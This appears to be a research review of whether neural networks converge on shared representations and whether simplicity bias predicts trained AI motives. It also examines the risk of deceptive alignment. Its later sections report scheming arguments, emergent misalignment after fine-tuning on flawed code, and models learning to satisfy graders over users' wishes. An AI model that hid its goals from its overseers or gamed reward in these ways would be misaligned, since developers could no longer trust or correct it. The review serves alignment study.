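*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, February 2026) argues that larger networks look more alike on some measures just because they are larger. If representations have many dimensions compared with the number of inputs, the similarity measure CKA is well above zero even for random numbers. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two networks with 12 layers each give 144 comparisons, but two with 48 layers give 2,304, and the highest of 2,304 chance scores will usually be higher than the highest of 144.

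To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions among the images and recalculated the highest score across layers. They repeated this many times to find a threshold τ that the shuffled scores exceed only about 5% of the time. A raw score s then becomes (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of image and language models. It reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. More capable language models matched the image models more closely on which inputs were neighbours, but not on how far apart the inputs were. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods. They leave open why this happens.

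*Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, May 2026) compared language models from eight families on 800 reasoning problems. Untrained models with random weights had an average CKA of 0.864 with each other, while trained models averaged 0.612. Neighbour overlap was also higher for untrained models, at 0.592 compared with 0.435. With five neighbours and 800 problems, chance would give an overlap of less than 0.01. Usama and Chang conclude that much of the similarity between models comes from their shared architecture and that training makes them less similar. The size of the CKA gap is uncertain, because other averages for trained models in the same paper are between 0.83 and 0.90, close to the figure for untrained ones.

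The result may still be consistent with simplicity bias. Many kinds of random networks tend to give similar outputs for similar inputs, so two of them may both preserve similarities already present in the text. In that case, the architecture's simplicity bias would itself make the untrained models alike. Usama and Chang did not test this.

They also found that two models were not more likely to give the same answer when their representations were more similar. CKA averaged 0.951 when two models gave different answers and 0.906 when they gave the same one. It was higher on problems that most models failed than on problems that most solved, except in mathematics, where it was lower. Similarity was 0.875 in the layers before a model's activity began to reveal whether its answer would be correct, and fell to 0.274 in the layers after. Usama and Chang interpret this as shared processing of the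 question followed by different reasoning. Late layers could also differ because each model prepares its output in its own format, so the drop is weaker evidence about reasoning than their title suggests. They cite a proof by Braun and others that, in linear networks, similarity in representations and similarity in function can be completely independent.

Also in May, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) proposed an explanation for shared neighbourhoods in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*. They describe a representation as a sum of a few attributes, such as "animal" or "red", plus noise. Two objects that share many attributes will be close together in any model that learns the attributes well, even if models weight the attributes differently and so disagree about exact distances. As evidence, they found that language models and text-embedding models agreed more about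 common words, which have more training data. In their account, the biases of different architectures and training methods reduce similarity.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) objected that neighbour overlap and CKA differ in two ways at once. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on them. The paper added a global measure that ignores exact distances, based on the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that joins all the inputs. The share of links that two models had in common still rose with model size after calibration, but the trend flattened when the lengths of the links also had to match. The paper argues that convergence is not just local, but that it concerns which inputs are related more than how far apart they are.

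In October, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) challenged both conclusions in *From Plato to Aristotle*. They pointed out that a minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. About 88% of the links that image and language models shared were of this kind, so the new global measure mostly repeated the local one.

Shi and colleagues object to the calibration behind the February result. The highest raw CKA may come from one pair of layers and the highest chance level from another. Suppose that a small model has a raw score of 0.40 and a chance level of 0.20, and a large one has a raw score of 0.50 and a chance level of 0.40. The calibrated scores are 0.25 and 0.17, so calibration makes the score decrease with size instead of increase. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, calibration changed the correlation between CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85.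 When they instead compared a fixed layer, either the middle or the last, the trend kept its direction after calibration in all four families they studied. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

The results also depend on how the representations are standardised and how many inputs are used. Standardising the representations differently reversed one family's trends in both CKA and neighbour overlap at the middle layer. When Shi and colleagues increased the number of images from 256 to 16,384 while still comparing ten neighbours, the typical overlap between image and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. With more images, each image's ten nearest neighbours are closer to it, so matching them requires finer agreement. But the overlap between Pythia models that differed only in their seeds hardly changed. Separate runs of one model therefore seem to share fine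 detail that image and language models do not.

### Does any of this test simplicity?

None of the papers in this dispute tests whether simplicity bias causes convergence, because none compares networks with stronger and weaker biases at the same accuracy. One chapter of Huh's doctoral thesis, *Parsimonious Principles of Deep Neural Networks* (2024), gives evidence that deep networks favour low-rank solutions, and the next presents the Platonic hypothesis. In one experiment, deeper ReLU networks had difficulty fitting high-rank linear functions that shallower ones fitted perfectly. This is evidence for the bias, but the thesis argues that the bias leads to convergence without testing it. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) also treats simplicity bias as the most relevant explanation, while *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) gives a theoretical argument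 that task variety is the key factor.

An experiment by Shi and colleagues comes closest to testing this. They trained linear autoencoders, which compress each input into a few numbers and then reconstruct it. Such a network can stretch its representation and compensate in the final layer, so many different representations can produce the same function. With plain gradient descent, none of 48 pairs of runs had closely matching distances or neighbours in their representations at any of the finite sample sizes. With a penalty on large weights, or with small starting weights, runs matched reliably once they had at least 4,096 training examples.

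A preference for small weights can therefore make separate runs more alike internally when they have already learned similar functions. This preference selects among different weights that compute the same function, whereas the simplicity bias Mingard and colleagues measured selects among functions. Image classifiers did not fully follow the same pattern, because when they trained on 250,000 images, the neighbours in a late layer matched in all 96 pairs of runs even without the penalty.

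### Clocks and pizzas

Similarity scores compare patterns of activity but don't show the steps a network takes. For small tasks, researchers can sometimes work out all of these steps. The standard example is modular addition, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number. Nanda, Chan and colleagues showed in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) that a small transformer had learned to do this with trigonometry.

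To see how the method works, take addition modulo 5, where 3 + 4 = 2. The network places the numbers 0 to 4 around a circle, 72° apart, and stores each one as the cosine and sine of its angle. The number 3 is at 216°, which gives (−0.81, −0.59), and 4 is at 288°, which gives (0.31, −0.95). To add the angles, the network uses the identities

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y,
sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y.

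The results are −0.81 and 0.59, the coordinates of 144°, which is the position of 2. The network then scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between its position and 144°. The answer 2 scores 1, the answers 1 and 3 score 0.31, and the answers 0 and 4 score −0.81.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues called this method the "clock" in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) and found that some networks use another one. A "pizza" network takes the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle instead of multiplying their coordinates. For example, 3 and 4 add up to 2, and their midpoint lies in the direction of 252°. The other pairs with that sum are 0 and 2, and 1 with itself, and their midpoints lie in the opposite direction, 72°. All three midpoints are on one line through the centre. Each answer has its own line, so the lines divide the circle like cuts through a pizza. The network only has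 to identify the line, which it can do with absolute values.

The midpoint of two numbers on nearly opposite sides of the circle lies close to the centre, where the lines are hard to tell apart. The midpoint of 3 and 4 is 0.81 from the centre, but the midpoint of 0 and 2 is only 0.31 from it. A pizza network's confidence on a given circle therefore depends on the difference between the two numbers, unlike a clock network's. Both kinds of network use several circles with the numbers in different orders, so one circle can make up for another's weakness on a given pair. If consecutive numbers are 144° apart instead of 72°, for example, the midpoint of 0 and 2 is 0.81 from the centre.

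Zhong and colleagues found that transformers with ordinary attention tended to learn the clock method, while those with attention fixed to be uniform tended to learn the pizza method. The clock method requires multiplying one input by another, which ordinary attention can do, so the architecture affects which method is easier to build. Small changes to the settings or starting weights could also change the method a network learned, and some networks used several at once, though all of them gave the same correct answers.

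Runs that use the same method can still differ in which circles they use. When the modulus is a prime number, these circles are equally simple, because multiplying every number by a constant turns one circle into another and leaves the rules of addition unchanged. A bias toward simplicity therefore doesn't favor any of them, and which ones a run uses can depend on the seed. This choice does not affect the answers, unlike a choice between equally simple rules that disagree on unfamiliar inputs.

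McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues later looked for a description that covers both methods in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025). They compared the networks to the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from several remainders. For example, 8 is the only number below 15 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 5. In the networks, each group of neurons narrows the answer down to a set of roughly evenly spaced numbers, and only the correct answer fits all the sets well. Clock and pizza networks use the same algorithm at this level of description, but not at the level of individual multiplications and midpoints.

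The path a network takes through training can also affect how efficiently it encodes features. In the talk *Same features, different encodings* (2025), Manning-Coe compared networks that learned steadily with networks that first memorised their training data and generalised much later. On three tasks, including modular addition and handwritten digits, both kinds of network learned the same features, but how efficiently they encoded them could differ by up to a factor of ten.

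### A circuit that keeps appearing

Induction heads in language models are a clearer case of separate runs building the same mechanism. If a story has mentioned "Mrs Dalloway" and "Mrs" appears again, an induction head raises the probability that "Dalloway" comes next. First, a head in an earlier layer records at each position which token came just before it. The induction head then finds a position whose preceding token was "Mrs" and copies the token there.

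Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, found these heads in transformers of many sizes with at least two layers. The heads formed within a narrow window early in training, just as the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. Ordinary one-layer models never formed them, because the second step needs the result of the first. When the researchers changed the architecture so that a single layer could compare a token's predecessor directly, one-layer models showed the same sudden improvement.

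Removing induction heads from small models showed that the heads caused much of this ability. For large models, the evidence is mostly that the heads and the ability appear together. Repeated phrases are common in almost any text, so training strongly rewards copying them in every run, and the transformer architecture provides a short way to do it. These experiments therefore cannot separate a preference for simple mechanisms from the effects of shared data and architecture. Two runs that both learn induction heads may also form different numbers of them or form them in different positions, so their internals are not necessarily identical.

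## Can the outcome of training an AI system be predicted from simplicity?

AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, worry that two systems could behave identically in training for different reasons. One might do well because it has the intended goal, while the other has a different goal and has worked out that behaving well now will leave it free to pursue that goal later. Researchers call the second case deceptive alignment, or scheming. Both systems fit the training data equally well, so which one a developer gets depends on which kind of solution training favours.

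If training reliably ends at the simplest solution, researchers might be able to predict an AI system's motives by working out which motives are simplest. That method fails if the result depends on details of the course of training, but developers may then be able to change the outcome by intervening early.

### Path dependence

*Path dependence in ML inductive biases* (Hebbar and Hubinger, 2022) describes these two possibilities. It defines path dependence as how sensitive a model's behaviour is to the details of its training, and describes what one would see at each extreme. A "circuit" in the table is a group of connected parts of a network that do one job, such as an induction head and the earlier head it relies on.

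| | High path dependence | Low path dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Separate runs | Form different circuits | End with much the same result |
| Circuits learned early | Survive to the end | Often give way to better ones |
| A check halfway through training | Predicts the final model well | May no longer hold at the end |
| Predicting the result | Requires following the order of learning | Requires only comparing the possible end points |
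| Different developers | May get different motives from similar methods | Get similar motives |

High and low path dependence each have advantages and drawbacks. Suppose researchers can verify that a system answers honestly, but only while it is fairly weak. With high path dependence, that honesty would probably last as the system improved, but a second developer who copied the method with small changes might get a dishonest system.

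Hebbar and Hubinger mostly took no position on which extreme is closer to the truth. They treated path dependence as a set of properties that they suspected, without proof, would occur together. Later evidence suggests that some of these properties can occur without the others. Jordan's image classifiers were sensitive to a tiny change in one starting weight but, unlike the hundred copies of BERT, did not fall into distinct groups. In *Same features, different encodings*, the path training took changed how networks encoded features but not the features themselves.

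### Hubinger's argument

Hubinger applied the distinction to motives in a talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*. As evidence for high path dependence, Hubinger cited the copies of BERT and the fact that identical set-ups in reinforcement learning sometimes succeed and sometimes fail. (Reinforcement learning scores the answers or actions a model tries and makes the high-scoring ones more likely.) As evidence for low path dependence, Hubinger cited the similarity between trained and randomly sampled networks, and networks that learn to do arithmetic exactly, after a long period of apparently learning nothing useful. Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence.

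The argument assumes training so varied and demanding that any successful system must fully understand what its developers want. Hubinger compares three kinds of system. An internally aligned system has the developers' goal built in. A corrigibly aligned one aims to find out what they want and do it. A deceptively aligned one has some other long-term goal and behaves well to get through training.

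In the low-path-dependence case, Hubinger divides each system's description into three parts: its knowledge of the world, its planning procedure, and its goal. All three systems need roughly the same knowledge and planning ability, so any difference in length comes from the goal. Internal alignment requires a full statement of what the developers want. Corrigible alignment requires a precise way to pick out whose wishes count and where to find them. Deceptive alignment works with any long-term goal, so the goal can be the simplest one.

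Suppose these goals take 500, 100 and 20 bits to describe. If each extra bit halves a solution's probability, the deceptive system is 2^80 times, or about 10^24 times, as likely as the corrigible one. Making the developers' wishes more complicated lengthens the first two descriptions but not the third, so on this argument the deceptive system eventually becomes the most likely. Hubinger points out that a deceptive system has to work out each time that doing what the developers want serves its own goal. This takes extra computation, so a bias towards fast algorithms would make such a system less likely.

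Hubinger also expects deception if path dependence is high, but this argument depends on the order in which a system learns things rather than on simplicity. Early in training, a system picks up rough substitutes for the intended goal, such as "go right" in a game where the coin is always on the right. Perfecting these substitutes takes many small improvements. But if the system already understands its training, it could reach top performance at once if one of the substitutes became a long-term goal, because it would then have a reason to do whatever training rewards.

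### How much does a simple goal save?

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) examines the case for expecting AI systems to scheme and puts the probability at about 25% if ordinary methods are used to train systems sophisticated enough to do so. He finds discussions of simplicity "often problematically vague" and separates three meanings. The first, which Hubinger uses, is the length of the program one would get by rewriting the network's algorithm in ordinary code. The second is the number of parameters the network uses for the algorithm. In the third, trivial sense, "simple" just means "probable", so saying that training favours simple solutions explains nothing.

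To estimate how many parameters a simple goal could save, Carlsmith considers a model with a trillion of them. If at most 1% represent concepts as complex as "honesty", and the model has at least 10,000 such concepts, each takes at most a million parameters on average. Leaving honesty out of the goal would then save about a millionth of the model. This overestimates the saving, because a schemer also needs the concept of honesty to appear honest. The saving is only the difference in parameters between using one concept the model already has as a goal and using another.

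That difference may be tiny. If the model had 2^50 concepts (about 10^15), a 50-bit label could identify any of them. At one parameter per bit, the largest plausible saving would be 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of the model.

Whether 50 bits is little or a lot depends on why training favours simplicity. Carlsmith finds it most compelling that a simpler algorithm leaves more parameters free for other work, and on that view 50 parameters out of a trillion are negligible. But Carlsmith also mentions the evidence from networks with random weights. If each extra bit halved the probability of a goal, which is roughly the most it does for functions in small networks, 50 bits would change the odds by a factor of about 10^15. With 10,000 concepts, the saving would be about 13 bits and the factor about 10,000. So the argument needs a measurement of how strongly large networks prefer simple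 goals, which neither Hubinger nor Carlsmith has.

Carlsmith points out that if training strongly favours simple goals and the path it takes doesn't affect the result, a system trained to collect gold coins might end up with whatever long-term goal is simplest, such as maximising the amount of hydrogen, even if hydrogen never came up in training. Carlsmith doubts this, partly because the path probably does affect the result.

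The argument also doesn't establish that separate runs would learn the same goal. If one long-term goal were clearly simplest, every run would acquire it. But if 10,000 goals were equally short, two runs would both scheme but share a goal only one time in 10,000. Simplicity could then predict the kind of motive a run acquires but not the specific motive, just as it can't predict which of 50 equally simple coordinates a network will use.

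### The dispute over counting

Much of the case for expecting AI systems to scheme rests on a counting argument. In the general form that *counting arguments in ai safety* (2026) describes, someone drawing from a space with many more Xs than Ys should expect an X unless they have a strong reason to expect a Y. Applied to scheming, the argument is that many goals would lead a system to scheme, while few would lead it to behave well for the intended reason.

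In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Belrose and Pope objected that the same reasoning would show that neural networks never generalise. They consider a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so about 10^430,096,561 functions fit the examples, and almost all of them fail on other pairs. Counting functions would therefore lead one to expect the network to fail on new pairs, but trained networks do generalise. Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when there is no reason to prefer any. Its results depend on how one divides up the possibilities. For example, dividing them into "it happens" and "it doesn't" would give every event a probability of one half.

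They also deny that a trained system must have a separate goal. On their view, networks learn many habits that depend on context, and a "goal" is a convenient summary of the resulting behaviour. If so, the description length of the goal alone would not measure anything in the network. They put the probability that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

Commenters agreed that one shouldn't weight all functions equally, but denied that the argument for scheming requires it. Simple functions correspond to more settings of the weights, so counting weight settings predicts that networks will generalise. One commenter called counting and simplicity "two sides of the same coin". Leaving a goal unspecified shortens the description by the number of bits needed to choose among the goals that would work. In the example with 10,000 concepts, this saves about 13 bits because that is how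 many it takes to choose one of 10,000 goals.

Another commenter asked what counting the possibilities still adds once one weights them by simplicity, and gave the example of a game in which the coin was always at the right-hand edge. The trained player learned to go right instead of seeking the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training episodes fixed this, although countless strange rules would also have fitted the new examples. The defenders answered that moving the coin works because a player that only goes right then loses points. A schemer would collect the coin wherever it was, so no training example would count against it.

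This answer assumes that the system can already scheme. The commenter who equated counting with simplicity conceded that counting provides "negligible evidence" of doom if the awareness needed for scheming is ruled out for other reasons. Belrose and Pope's example therefore refutes a count that treats all functions as equally likely, an assumption that measurements on networks with random weights also rule out. It doesn't refute a weighted count, but no one in the exchange had measured how much weight different goals should get.

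Belrose and Pope offer a similar parody of the simplicity argument: a network that overfits could return a constant outside its training set, which is simpler than adding correctly. This parody is less convincing because the network would have to record which 992 of the 100 million problems were in its training set. That record alone takes about 18,000 bits, far more than the rule for addition. A schemer would not need such a list if it could tell from general knowledge whether it was in training.

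They also argue that networks prefer functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour sharply when it sees an opportunity. But a system that behaves badly on only a few rare inputs still has low average sensitivity. Like the 20-bit function with 100 random exceptions, it could count as simple on one measure and complex on another.

### From a table of outputs to a goal

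The best measurements of simplicity bias show how far small tables of outputs can be compressed, while Hubinger's argument is about the length of the algorithm inside a system that understands the world. Kolmogorov complexity connects the two in theory, but three of the earlier findings make it hard to infer one from the other in practice.

The bound on P(f) implies that likely functions are simple, but it allows a simple function to be unlikely. For example, random networks almost never compute parity, which is a simple function. So even if a deceptive goal has a short description, training isn't necessarily likely to find that goal.

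The preference for simplicity is also too weak to guarantee the simplest solution, since random networks with ordinary starting weights were about equally likely to compute a function at any level of complexity. Hubinger compares the shortest goal in each class, which is a reasonable approximation only if each extra bit carries a large penalty.

Finally, description length failed to predict the result even for strings of brackets. Two-layer transformers tended to follow the nesting rule, although it has the longer description. If researchers cannot reliably tell which of two bracket rules is simpler for a given network, they have little basis for ranking the simplicity of goals such as "be helpful" and "maximise hydrogen".

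Marty and colleagues measure the difficulty of each cue separately. This would be hard to do for motives, because a system with the intended goal and a schemer would need the same training data and give the same answers on it.

Some theory extends ideas about simplicity from classifiers to systems that act. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) predicts that reinforcement learning moves from simple policies with high regret to complex ones with low regret. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and its regret is how far its reward falls short of the best possible. The paper measures complexity by the geometry of the regret function around a solution. In a small grid world, regret fell in sharp steps while this measure rose. The result supports the idea that learning happens in stages, but it concerns the complexity of behaviour in one environment,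 where a policy need not represent any goal.

### When every seed agrees but the recipe matters

Even if a hundred training runs with different random seeds gave the same result, a slightly different training method might not. Commenters on Hebbar and Hubinger's post discussed a case in which all but one in 10^15 random starts lead to the same outcome. Repeating the training would never reveal the other outcome. But singling out a one-in-10^15 possibility takes only about 50 bits of information, or 50 yes-or-no choices, and a simple deliberate change to training can provide that.

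One commenter gave the example of a two-layer network, 500 neurons wide, trained on artificial data. Training with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights produced a different boundary between the classes than training without it. Applying the penalty for only about the first 100 steps also changed the boundary, and the difference from ordinary training lasted for at least 5,000 more steps. Another commenter agreed that such interventions probably work but would not call this path dependence, because the path hardly affects the outcome among runs of the original method.

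The two commenters agree about the facts but disagree about the word. Agreement between seeds shows that a result doesn't depend on the random choices within one training recipe, but developers use different recipes. In the earlier two-point example, plain gradient descent takes every seed to one boundary, and Adam takes every seed to a different one. A developer who compared only seeds would find no variation with either optimizer.

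### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning experiments have tested whether a model can learn a general solution instead of a narrow one because the general one is easier to learn. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to some questions unrelated to code. This did not happen when the prompts in the examples explained that the flawed code was for a computer security class, so the flawed code alone was not the cause.

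Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) asked in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* why the bad behaviour spreads. They found that a model can learn to behave badly in one area only, but only when training also penalises it for changing its answers elsewhere. The general solution, in which the bad behaviour spreads, fitted the training data better for a given size of change to the weights, and random disturbances damaged it less. Both properties are loosely measures of simplicity, the first close to small weights and the second to flatness. The researchers built on an earlier finding that models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets come to share a direction in their internal activity, and that removing this direction greatly reduces the bad behaviour.

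So different narrow datasets can lead to the same broad solution, apparently because it is easy to learn. This is some of the best evidence that a preference for easy solutions can shape something like a motive. However, before fine-tuning, the models had already been trained on a lot of text about good and bad characters. "Generally bad" may be easy to reach because that earlier training left a direction representing it. If so, the solution is simple relative to that starting point, and models with different earlier training might not share it.

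### Learning to please the grader

Reinforcement learning can reward motives that differ from the intended one. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes reward-hacking, in which a model gets a high score in a way its designers didn't intend, from reward-seeking, in which it reasons about what will score highly and acts on that. A boat in a video game that spins in circles to collect points is reward-hacking, even though it has no concept of reward. A model that decides against cheating on a programming test only because the grader would probably notice is reward-seeking but not reward-hacking.

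In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark and colleagues tested for reward-seeking by changing what a model believes about its grader, the program or model that scores its answers. If a model switches to a style of code after learning that the grader gives it higher scores, it might be trying to score well, or it might have inferred that users like that style too. The researchers therefore used invented documents to teach the model that the grader rewards one thing and its users or developers want another, then observed which it followed. They tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from several stages of a single training run that included no safety training, and later versions more often did what the grader rewards.

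The effect may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after its reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The models differ in many ways, including how they were trained, so we can't tell from these two results which part of the training matters.

One candidate is the variety of the training tasks. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to compare reward-seeking with behaviours that score well without considering reward. As an illustration, suppose that training makes 400 updates, split evenly between environments, and that each update multiplies by 1.05 the weight of every strategy that worked. Each environment has its own habit that works only there. Reward-seeking works everywhere but starts with a millionth of the weight of any one habit. With two environments, each habit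 gets 200 updates and ends about 58 times as common as reward-seeking. With ten, each habit gets only 40 updates, and reward-seeking ends about 42 times as common as any one habit. In the paper's toy model, too, enough variety can make up for a very low starting probability.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, gives a formal account of the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The researchers checked the account on several training set-ups and models. The account predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computation, favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. One strategy for a hundred environments may also have a shorter description than a hundred separate habits, but the prediction is based on how often training reinforces each strategy, so it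 could hold even if networks had no preference for short descriptions.

This kind of selection could make separate runs more alike or less alike. If the pressure towards one strategy is strong, every seed should end up with it. If several strategies earn the same reward, an early lead can decide which one a run learns. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* illustrates these "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which the model's state before reinforcement learning shapes the result. A behaviour that is already common gets more chances to earn reward, and so becomes more common.

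*Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) shows how far runs can spread when training applies almost no outside pressure. Zhong trained a small language model, Qwen3.5-2B, on 2,400 prompts, mostly about the model itself. After each answer, the model chose its own reward from 0 to 9, with no criteria. Zhong asked for the reward in two ways and ran 30 random seeds for each. All 60 runs began with the same model, and runs that shared a way of asking received the same prompts in the same order. The runs ended with different personas. Some claimed human-like feelings, one kind professed loyalty to the Party, and another produced strings of hyphenated words. Zhong calls this mostly a toy project, and many of the trained models said "yes" to almost any question, which inflates their claims to be conscious.

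Almost any persona could earn a high reward in that experiment, so the data did little to narrow down which persona the model would learn. The training of o3 was far more constrained, and a second run might well have come to favour the grader too. Højmark and colleagues followed only one run, so their measurements can't show whether it would.
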